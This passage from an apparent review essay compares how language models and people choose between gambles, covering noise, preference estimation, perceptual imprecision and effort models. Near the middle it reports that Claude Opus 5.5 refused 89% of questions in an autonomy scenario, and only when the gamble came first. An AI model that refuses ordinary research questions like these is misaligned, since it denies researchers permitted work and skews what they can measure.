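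Ge and colleagues fitted a form of prospect theory with a utility exponent, a probability-weighting parameter, and separate precision parameters for gains and losses, so that they could estimate preference and noise separately. They limited every parameter to between 0.01 and 1,000. The maximizing agent never errs, so in their model it has a precision of 1,000, the upper limit. A reasoning model that never errs should also reach that limit, because error-free choices give no finite estimate of precision. A fitted value of 1,000 therefore means only that precision was too high to measure, and two models with that value may differ greatly in how they would choose between options closer in value.

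The limit also affects the measure of loss aversion, which Ge and colleagues calculate as the ratio of loss precision to gain precision. When both are at 1,000, the ratio is exactly 1, which looks like an absence of loss aversion even if the data contain no information about it. The utility exponent has a similar problem. Suppose a model always takes a 70% chance of $100 over a sure $60 and does not distort the probability. Any exponent above 0.70 fits, including values well above 1 that imply risk seeking. Three pairs of gambles cannot narrow this range much, so it is safer to say that the reasoning models' choices are consistent with risk neutrality than that their exponent is 1.

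Paired open-weight models suggest where the difference comes from. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B fell among the conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics chose much more like the maximizing agent. The same split appeared between the two versions of Qwen3 30B and of Olmo 3 7B. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key factor and that other parts of training matter little. Each pair shares an architecture but not final weights, so the comparison shows an effect of training, which may or may not depend on the model writing out its reasoning. The requests for explanations don't settle whether it does. Models were typically closest to the maximizing agent when asked for a one-sentence justification, and further from it when asked for no explanation or a mathematical one. If written calculation were all that mattered, the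 mathematical request should have brought them closest.

Replacing stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs moved all the frontier models away from maximizing expected payoff, the conversational models dramatically and the reasoning models moderately. The two formats can also lead a model to different beliefs about the odds, because a list of past payoffs is only a sample. In 20 random draws from a gamble that wins 70% of the time, the share of wins has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A model that picks the option with the highest average listed payoff may therefore choose one with a lower expected payoff, even though its preference hasn't changed.

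*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated risk aversion and choice consistency for five models and 120 people. It used a version of the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees the ratio of colours (from 6:4 to 9:1), guesses the colour of the box hiding the coin, and decides how much to bet. Two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reason before they answer.

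| Model | Reasons first | Typical bet | Risk aversion compared with people | Consistency compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | Below 50% | Higher | Not higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | Below 30% | Higher | Not higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Above 60% | Lower | Not higher |
| o4-mini | Yes | About 90% | Lower | Higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | About 90% | Lower | Higher |

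The two reasoning models were the most consistent of the five, but that would happen by chance one time in ten. Risk aversion doesn't separate the reasoning models from the others, because Claude, which didn't use reasoning, was also less risk averse than people. In another task, where players had to learn the payoffs of four decks of cards, all five models chose more consistently than people did, so the advantage in consistency isn't specific to reasoning.

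Li and colleagues describe the two reasoning models as strongly risk seeking and say the models adjusted their bets to the odds less than people did. Risk neutrality would produce much the same behaviour. If a correct guess wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, as in the usual version of the task, each point bet at 6:4 gains 0.2 points on average. A risk-neutral player therefore bets as much as the rules allow at every ratio. Someone with logarithmic utility (r = 1) and no wealth outside the game would bet 20% of their points at 6:4 and 80% at 9:1. With the same payoffs and no outside wealth, a 90% bet at 6:4 corresponds to an r of about 0.14, and any lower r predicts a bet at least as large. Bets this close to the maximum cannot show whether the models are risk neutral or risk seeking.

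When a player nearly always places the largest bet, its choices don't separate preference from noise very well. The player could have very low risk aversion, or moderately low risk aversion and high consistency, since both make the largest bet more likely. Rounds in which large bets have a negative expected value would help, because only a risk seeker would prefer those bets.

### The trend across generations

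Reasoning models are often newer than the conversational models they are compared with. Mikaelson and colleagues, most of them at Rethink Priorities, measured how much risk attitudes change between model generations when built-in reasoning is off. They offered fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the familiar ladder of sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They varied the answer format, the order of the options, whether the amounts appeared together or separately, and whether the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer.

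Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The CRRA coefficient r fell from about 0.29 to 0.10 and then 0.07. The smaller models changed less regularly. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.23 at GPT-4 to 10.02 at GPT-4.1 in the mini series, and fell from 8.97 at GPT-4 to 7.06 at GPT-5.4 in the nano series. By GPT-5.6, every size was within half a token of what Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk neutrality.

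Built-in reasoning was off throughout, so it cannot have caused this trend. The trend includes the step from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1, the two models Ge and colleagues used as examples of conversational and reasoning behaviour. Some of the difference they found between these models may therefore come from other changes in training. Estimating what reasoning adds would require testing GPT-5.1 on the same gambles with reasoning off and on.

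Mikaelson and colleagues call 9.49 "perfect risk neutrality", although the gamble's expected value is 10. The estimate probably falls below 10 because the ladder of sure amounts has only whole tokens. If a model takes the gamble over a sure 9 but always takes a sure 10, it switches somewhere between the two, and the fitted curve puts the switch near the middle. For several newer models, the reported estimate is 9.50 with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98, which covers almost exactly the gap between 9 and 10. An expected-value maximizer that takes the sure 10 when the options tie would produce this result, but so would a model with any r from just above 0 to about 0.13. Adding sure amounts of 9.5 and 9.9 tokens would narrow that range.

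Noise also fell from each generation to the next at every model size, with one exception in the mini series. The paper measures noise as "sampling stability", the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent in tokens, so a lower number means a more stable model. For four 2026 models at their default reasoning settings, it was 0.002 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. The paper's text calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others, but it was the least stable of the four on every measure reported. Its certainty equivalent moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the amounts together or separately, and by 0.95 tokens depending on the order of the options. Neither change affected the other three models.

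Sampling stability also depends on where the certainty equivalent lies between the amounts offered, so it is an imperfect measure of the noise scale. A model with a noise scale of 0.1 tokens and a certainty equivalent of 9.5 takes the sure amount in under 1% of replies at 9 tokens and over 99% at 10, so its estimate barely varies. A model with the same noise scale but a certainty equivalent of 9.1 takes the sure 9 tokens in 27% of replies, so its estimate varies more. Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 in a related experiment with the same gamble. Some of its apparent instability could come from having a preference near a whole number, although this would not explain its sensitivity to presentation.

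Another of their measures, the range of sure amounts over which the share of sure choices rises from 25% to 75%, is closer to the noise scale. For a logistic curve, this range is about 2.2σ. They call a model's switch gradual if the range is at least one step of the ladder. In 21 tests that included bare gambles and realistic scenarios, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several, and the other six models rarely or never did. On the token ladder, "not gradual" means only that σ is below about 0.46 tokens, because the steps are too coarse to show how far below.

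### Evidence for an expected-value rule

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that noise and risk aversion fall together because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one. This rule would move the certainty equivalent to the expected value, and it would remove most of the noise because it gives the same answer however the question is worded. On this account, a change of decision rule explains both declines, so there are no separate changes in preference and precision to estimate.

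Comparing prompted reasoning with immediate answers supports this account. In the earlier generations, certainty equivalents were closer to the expected value when the prompt asked for reasoning than when it asked for only an answer. They were also closer when the model saw all eleven sure amounts together. Both changes make it easier to calculate and compare. Less noise alone should not move a fitted certainty equivalent, so the difference between the reasoning and answer-only prompts is probably the most direct evidence that asking for reasoning can change the measured preference itself. The evidence would be stronger with a noise scale for each prompt type, but Mikaelson and colleagues average their stability measure over the two.

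Written explanations also provide evidence. Mikaelson and colleagues paired an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and had two other language models label the replies to realistic scenarios and to a token gamble with money attached. The labellers did not know which model had written each reply. They labelled all 13,538 replies that went against expected value and a sample of those that followed it.

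The older models could usually do the arithmetic. All models except GPT-5.6, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 stated an expected value in at least 93% of their replies that went against expected value, and the figure was rarely wrong. But GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 gave the scenario more weight than the numbers more often than their successors did. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose in all seven families, including from 35% to 93% for the GPT models.

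So for choices with a written explanation, the change was mostly in how the models used expected values, not in whether they could calculate them. That is a change in the decision rule, so calling the older behaviour noise would be misleading. The labels cannot show what limited the models when they answered immediately, because those replies contain no explanation to label. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not give the real cause of its choice.

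Models can choose consistently without maximizing expected value. In three scenarios where the low outcome had a stated, mechanical consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank, models firmly avoided the risk. Changes in wording moved their certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the payoff range. In three other scenarios, where the model had to decide for itself how bad the low outcome was, the shifts were 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively infer that stability depends on whether the model can settle on one rule, whichever rule that is. This fits a mixture of rules across reasoning traces better than one preference with a shrinking random shock. It is also compatible with the preference-reversal experiment, where more reasoning mainly made the answers less variable.

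These models do not always value gambles at their expected value either. To test the effect of stakes, Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with an even chance of paying half the expected value or one and a half times it, with expected values from $10 to $10 million. The prompt stated the expected value and asked for reasoning before the answer, so the models should not have been hindered by the calculation or by a lack of written reasoning. The table shows how far the certainty equivalent fell below the expected value, and the r each figure would imply under CRRA utility.

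| Model | Shortfall at $10 | Shortfall at $10 million | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | 8% | 0 to 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.75 to 1.9 |

Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake. CRRA utility assumes that r is the same at every stake, but r changed with the stakes for all four models in the table, so no single r describes any model's choices. Comparing reasoning conditions at $10 could show that reasoning makes a model risk neutral, while the same comparison at $10 million could show that the model is clearly risk averse in both conditions.

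Expected-value maximization also gives little guidance when probabilities are unknown. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3 two bets matched in expected value, one with a known 50% chance and one with an unknown chance, the thinking model strongly preferred the known one. A maximizer that considered the bets equal would be indifferent, so something else must have determined the choice.

Claude Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend in current models. It was strongly risk averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, most strongly in those about an AI system's own autonomy and influence. With bare tokens, it had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 when choosing for itself, 9.48 for another AI system and 7.98 for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 9.50 in all three cases. Opus 5 typically calculated the expected value and then weighed it against other considerations, so a model can reason at length,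 get the arithmetic right and still avoid risk.

Some of this measured risk aversion may instead reflect how much the model values what is on offer. In one reply to the autonomy scenario, Opus 5 chose between a sure option that let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble that allowed either 10 or 80. It noted that the gamble averaged 45, said that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake, and took the 14. A risk-neutral chooser that preferred less autonomy would do the same, because 14 is well below 45. But the fitted certainty equivalent is based on the assumption that more autonomy is better, so this choice counts as extreme risk aversion. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate attitudes to risk from the value that a model places on each good.

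The analysis excludes the successor model, Opus 5.5, because it refused so many of the questions. On the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Any estimate from the remaining replies would have come almost entirely from one order of presentation, making it impossible to separate position bias from preference.

### Older models that became more human-like

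More advanced models were not always closer to expected value. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve earlier models, including the Claude 2 and 3 and Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 generations, classic questions from psychology. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as how to draw conclusions from new evidence. They classified each answer as rational, human-like or neither.

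On questions about preferences, the more advanced models gave more of the irrational answers that people give. Claude 2 gave the human answer to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, the more advanced models gave more correct answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

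Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback taught the models human preferences, while more data and computing power helped them with questions that have a correct answer. But less noise could also have made the models look more human-like. In one question, people imagine receiving $1,000 and choose between gaining another $500 for sure and an even chance of gaining another $1,000 or nothing. They then imagine receiving $2,000 instead and choose between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The final amounts are the same in both versions, yet most people take the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second.

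Suppose a model shares this human preference and gives its preferred answer to each version with probability q. It then shows the human pattern with probability q² and a consistent pattern, which counts as rational, with probability 2q(1 − q). If q is 0.6, the human pattern appears 36% of the time and the rational one 48%. If q rises to 0.9, the figures are 81% and 18%. The model would seem to have become more human and less rational, even though only its noise had changed. Asking each version repeatedly would show whether this had happened.

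The questions are also among the best known in psychology, and larger models may be better at recalling the usual human answers. Mikaelson and colleagues used less familiar amounts and an invented currency. That difference, along with later model generations and more mathematical training, could explain why their trend is towards expected value. Training on mathematics may lead a model to treat a choice between gambles as a problem with a correct answer, which is how Bini and colleagues' more advanced models already treated questions about beliefs. With a prompt alone, Bini and colleagues made a model's answers modestly more rational, on preferences as well as beliefs, by telling it to think of itself as a rational investor who follows expected utility.

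## When noise and preference cannot be separated

The methods above assume that noise can fall without changing the certainty equivalent, so they count any change in the certainty equivalent as a change in preference. This assumption fails if noise affects how the chooser perceives the amounts. In that case, a chooser that sensibly allows for its own imprecision can look risk averse even if it doesn't dislike risk.

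### How imprecise numbers produce risk aversion

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, set out this theory for human choices. They start from research showing that when people estimate at a glance how many dots are on a screen, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the number, and they tend to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. They argue that people judge payoffs with the same rough sense of size. Someone can repeat "$31.40" perfectly and still rely on that rough sense when comparing it with a chance of winning more.

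In the simplest case, the chooser perceives the logarithm of each amount with a normally distributed error of standard deviation ν. It also has a prior, an expectation about which amounts are usual, in which log amounts have a standard deviation of ψ. Its best estimate of a log amount is an average of the perceived value and the prior mean. The weight on the perceived value is

w = ψ²/(ψ² + ν²)

With exact perception, w is 1. The noisier the perception, the more the estimate shrinks towards the usual amount.

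Utility is linear, so the chooser simply wants the most money on average. The gamble pays X with a known probability p and otherwise nothing, and the alternative is a sure amount s. The chooser takes the gamble if p times its estimate of X is larger than its estimate of s. The prior mean affects both estimates equally and cancels, so the condition is

w × (perceived ln X − perceived ln s) > ln(1/p)

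Because the errors are symmetric, the chooser takes the gamble half the time when w ln(X/s) = ln(1/p), which gives

X/s = (1/p)^(1/w)

At p = 0.5, the prize has to be twice the sure amount when w = 1, which is a fair gamble, and 2.38 times the sure amount when w = 0.8. Shrinking both amounts towards the same value brings them closer together, so at w = 0.8 a prize that is twice the sure amount typically seems only 1.74 times as large. The chance of winning is still one half, because the chooser knows it exactly.

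The table shows the effect of noise when ψ is 0.35. The last column is the r that an analyst would calculate from the certainty equivalent.

| Perceptual noise ν | Weight w | Ratio X/s at indifference | Certainty equivalent of an even chance of 20 | Apparent r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.175 | 0.80 | 2.38 | 8.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.0875 | 0.94 | 2.09 | 9.6 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 0 |

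If reasoning reduced ν from 0.175 to almost zero, the certainty equivalent would rise from 8.4 to 10 and the choice curve would become steeper. The standard comparison would then favour the version in which both preference and precision change. The analyst would report that r had fallen from 0.2 to 0, even though the chooser's aim had not changed.

More data would not reveal the mistake, because w takes the place of 1 − r in the formula for the certainty equivalent. If the chooser also has CRRA utility with r below 1, indifference requires

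X/s = (1/p)^(1/(w(1 − r)))

Choices at one level of noise reveal only the product w(1 − r). A product of 0.8 could come from noisy perception and no risk aversion, or from exact perception and an r of 0.2. The slope of the choice curve helps measure ν, but w also depends on ψ, which the analyst cannot observe. Khaw and colleagues therefore warn against treating a person's typical choice as their preference with the noise removed.

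### Evidence from people

The theory can explain why someone might be risk averse even when only a few cents are at stake. One subject in a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee would pay 5 cents for an even chance of winning only if the prize was at least about 10.7 cents, 7% more than a fair gamble would pay. If risk aversion comes from a curved utility of wealth, people should be almost neutral about such a gamble, because it barely changes their wealth. A curve that bends enough to explain the subject's choices would imply absurd caution about large bets. Perceptual noise can explain the same premium with a ν of only about 0.07.

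Khaw and colleagues gave 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices each between a sure amount and a gamble. The sure amount ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the gamble offered a 58% chance of a prize between one and four times the sure amount. They chose awkward numbers to discourage exact arithmetic and repeated the questions in random order.

The theory predicts that choice shares depend only on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. The observed shares nearly matched this prediction, although the curve for $31.40 was flatter than the others. The theory also fitted far better than CRRA utility with noise on expected utility. Even with separate parameters for each person, the data favoured the theory by a factor of more than 10²⁶.

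That factor is weaker support than it seems. CRRA utility with noise proportional to the payoffs gives the same choice probabilities, with 1 − r in place of w, so it would fit equally well. The comparison is good evidence that noise grows with the payoffs, but it doesn't show where risk aversion comes from.

The better evidence is that noise and risk aversion are correlated, which a theory with separate parameters for the two does not predict. Among the 19 students whose choices depended mainly on the ratio, those with noisier choices were generally more risk averse. Both quantities come from the same fitted curve, so errors in the fit could account for some of this correlation. A replication by Garcia and others, which Khaw and colleagues cite, avoids that problem by measuring noise separately, in a task that asked people which of two groups of dots was larger. This measure predicted how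 random and how risk averse their choices between gambles were.

Experiments that burden people's memory give less clear evidence. Several found that people take fewer risks while they hold a list of letters or numbers in mind. Olschewski and colleagues (2018) found that the burden made choices more random but had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on risk aversion. Khaw and colleagues object that this study added noise to an expected utility model, which did not fit their own data well. A higher count of safe choices is weak evidence for the theory, since random errors alone can raise the count when the list of choices is lopsided.

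### Noise that depends on effort

Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, keep preference and noise separate, but they let the noise depend on whether a question seems worth the effort. With probability E, a person makes enough effort to choose the option they prefer. Otherwise they pick at random:

P(riskier) = E × P(prefers riskier) + (1 − E)/2

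E = Φ(b₀ + b₁B − b₂K)

P(prefers riskier) = Φ((r* − r)/σᵣ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. B measures the benefit of choosing well, taken to be the percentage gap between the two expected payoffs. K measures the difficulty of choosing well, which depends on how complex the question is and how late it comes in the session. The last line is the earlier random preference model, with r drawn from a normal distribution instead of a logistic one. So 1 − E is a tremble whose size varies with the question.

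They fitted this model to 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school, who each made 55 choices between two gambles and received the payoff from one decision drawn at random. In 30 simple questions, the chance of the higher payoff rose by 10 percentage points with each row of the list, and the last row had a dominated option. In 25 more complex questions, the average payoff and the spread rose together, and no row was obviously easy. Almost 90% of the students never switched to the other option and then back within a simple list, but two thirds did on the complex lists.

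Mistakes on questions far from indifference, including choosing a dominated option, suggest a lack of effort rather than a fluctuating r. Comparing these mistakes across questions then shows how effort responds to its costs and benefits.

| Questions | Sufficient effort, median student | Median r, effort ignored | Median r, effort included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Almost always | 0.68 | 0.68 |
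| Complex | About 60% of the time | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Ignoring effort therefore raised the estimate on the complex questions by about 50%. The bias was largest for students who often answered at random and whose r implied choosing the riskier gamble in most questions. Their random answers added safe choices, as in the lists that Andersson and colleagues studied.

The 50% figure comes from a comparison with a model that has no tremble. An ordinary tremble, estimated separately for the complex questions, would probably remove much of the bias. Belzil and Jagelka also predicted the students' choices in five further questions with six gambles each. Correcting for the expected bias roughly doubled the share of variation that their estimates of r explained, from 13% to 27% on the first question. But the correction depends on the estimated r, so part of that improvement results from how the correction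 is calculated. Students with higher estimated effort also did better on a separate numeracy test, after controlling for skills and personality, which is more persuasive evidence.

Like any tremble, a lack of effort doesn't move the true point of indifference, but it can bias the estimate from a fitted curve. Suppose a language model has a certainty equivalent of 8 tokens for an even chance of 20. When the sure amount is 9, 10 or 11, the expected values are so close that the model answers at random half the time, and otherwise it makes no errors. It then takes the sure amount in 75% of replies at each of those amounts. A logistic curve fitted to its choices at sure amounts from 2 to 14 gives a certainty equivalent of about 8.75. If reasoning removed the random answers, the estimate would fall to 8 and the model would seem to have become more risk averse. Testing sure amounts in small steps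 around the 50% point, or fitting a tremble that varies with the gap in expected value, would prevent this mistake.

### How to tell the accounts apart

All of the tests below are untested on language models, as far as the published evidence here goes. The most direct one varies perceptual noise by some means other than reasoning, for example by writing each payoff as a sum or in an unfamiliar format. If the theory of Khaw and colleagues holds, indifference satisfies

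ln(X/s)/ln(1/p) = (1 + ν²/ψ²)/(1 − r)

The left side is a straight line when plotted against ν², and its height at zero noise gives r. For example, if r is 0.2, ψ is 0.35 and the gamble is an even chance of winning 20, halving ν from 0.175 to 0.0875 raises the certainty equivalent from 6.8 to 8.0, and extending the line to zero noise gives a certainty equivalent of 8.4. The lines with and without reasoning should meet at the same height at zero noise if reasoning only reduces noise, but not if it changes the preference. Checking that the line is straight requires at least three levels of noise, and the range of payoffs should stay fixed because it may affect both ν and ψ.

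Measuring ν is harder in a language model than in a person. A person may perceive the same amount differently each time, but a language model that answers immediately computes the same logits whenever it receives the same prompt. Raising the temperature adds noise only after the model has valued the options. Any perceptual noise would have to appear as differences in how the model values the same options across equivalent prompts. The model might also distort amounts in the same way every time, as Schley and Peters proposed for people in 2014. Its certainty equivalent could then change with no change in measurable noise.

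Changing the stakes distinguishes some of the accounts. In direct choices, both perceptual noise and CRRA utility predict that choice shares stay the same when every payoff grows tenfold. An effort model could predict fewer errors at higher stakes, with the errors still centred on the same certainty equivalent. Bids distinguish perceptual noise from CRRA utility better than direct choices do. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), Khaw, Li and Woodford had 28 people bid for gambles, and the bids fell relative to expected value as the prize grew. CRRA utility predicts a constant ratio. In the noise theory, the ratio can fall because a bidder judges a whole range of possible bids imprecisely, whereas a chooser compares the gamble with one stated amount.

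Mikaelson and colleagues found some language models more cautious at $10 million than at $10, which the simplest version of the noise theory doesn't explain. Such a result would not refute the theory as a whole, because Khaw and colleagues allow for ordinary diminishing utility when the stakes are large.

Another test is whether clearer numbers have the same effect as more thinking. Khaw and colleagues describe experiments in which people moved further from risk neutrality when the probabilities were harder to read, and closer to it after watching several draws from the gamble. In an experiment by Oprea, people made much the same errors in valuing a certain payment of a fraction of a prize (10% of it, for example) as in valuing a 10% chance of winning the whole prize. Risk aversion cannot explain the errors with the certain payment, because that payment involved no risk.

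An experimenter could give language models the same pair of tasks, one offering a 58% chance of 27.40 and the other offering 58% of 27.40 for certain. If a model undervalues both equally when it answers immediately, and reasoning corrects both, then reasoning has probably improved its arithmetic without changing its attitude to risk. If reasoning changes only how the model values the gamble, a change in preference is more likely.

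Choices between losses provide a further check. In the noise theory, a chooser with w = 0.8 prefers an even chance of losing 20 to a sure loss of 9, although the gamble loses 10 on average. Less noise should therefore make the chooser gamble more for gains and less for losses, whereas greater risk tolerance alone would make it gamble more for both. This check cannot separate less noise from an expected-value rule, because both would produce the same pattern.

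Perceptual noise should make people look more risk averse over gains on any list, while a lack of effort can bias the estimate either way. Andersson and colleagues found correlations that changed sign between their two lists, which is easier to explain by random answers than by perceptual noise. The same person could still show both kinds of noise.

### The immediate answer or the considered one

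Even perfect measurements of a model's choices with and without reasoning would not show which condition reflects its preference. Buchanan and Foster treat the immediate choice as the default. Someone who delegates decisions to a language model cannot state their wishes for every case in advance, so the model's own attitude to risk determines the choice in the remaining cases. They argue that when aims conflict, no choice is correct in the abstract, so the trade-off is a matter of preference, not analysis. On this view, reasoning can correct a calculation but cannot establish how much risk is worth taking. The immediate answer is also the one whose logits researchers can read directly.

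But Buchanan and Foster also compare these one-letter answers to what psychologists call System 1, or fast, associative judgment. One would expect a model judging this way to misread some amounts. If it takes a sure 9 because it has underestimated the value of an even chance of 20, the choice is weak evidence of how it would trade return against risk.

In effort models, the considered answer is the better evidence of preference. Belzil and Jagelka define a person's preference as what they would choose with enough effort, so a choice made without effort contains no information about it. In their data, the median student still had an r of 0.68 on the simple questions, where effort was nearly complete, which suggests a dislike of risk that attention does not remove. Khaw and colleagues could reply that an attentive person may still judge amounts by feel. They accept that careful exact calculation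 would avoid the noise this introduces, and a language model that writes out the arithmetic is calculating in this way. If the model has no dislike of risk, its considered choices should then be close to those that maximise expected value. They would also be close if training had taught it an expected-value rule, as may have happened with newer models.

A third possibility is that the model has no preference until it reasons. Its immediate answer would then be a guess, and its reasoning would create the risk attitude expressed in the final answer. The mixed decision rules in some traces fit this view, and Khaw and colleagues suggest that whoever designs a choice may be able to influence even people's risk attitudes. Belzil and Jagelka warn against concluding from unstable choices that people have no true preferences. Once they allowed for effort, the standard deviation of r between choices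 was only about 0.01 for the median student, although it was 0.22 or more for a quarter of the students.

Whether a language model's reasoning uncovers an existing preference or builds one is partly testable. If reasoning uncovers a preference, differences in wording should matter less the longer the model reasons, and separate traces should produce similar certainty equivalents. If reasoning builds the preference, the certainty equivalent should depend on which considerations come up early in the trace, and resampling from the point where they appear should change it. Agreement between traces would not rule out that reasoning builds the preference, since training could have taught the model to build the same one every time.
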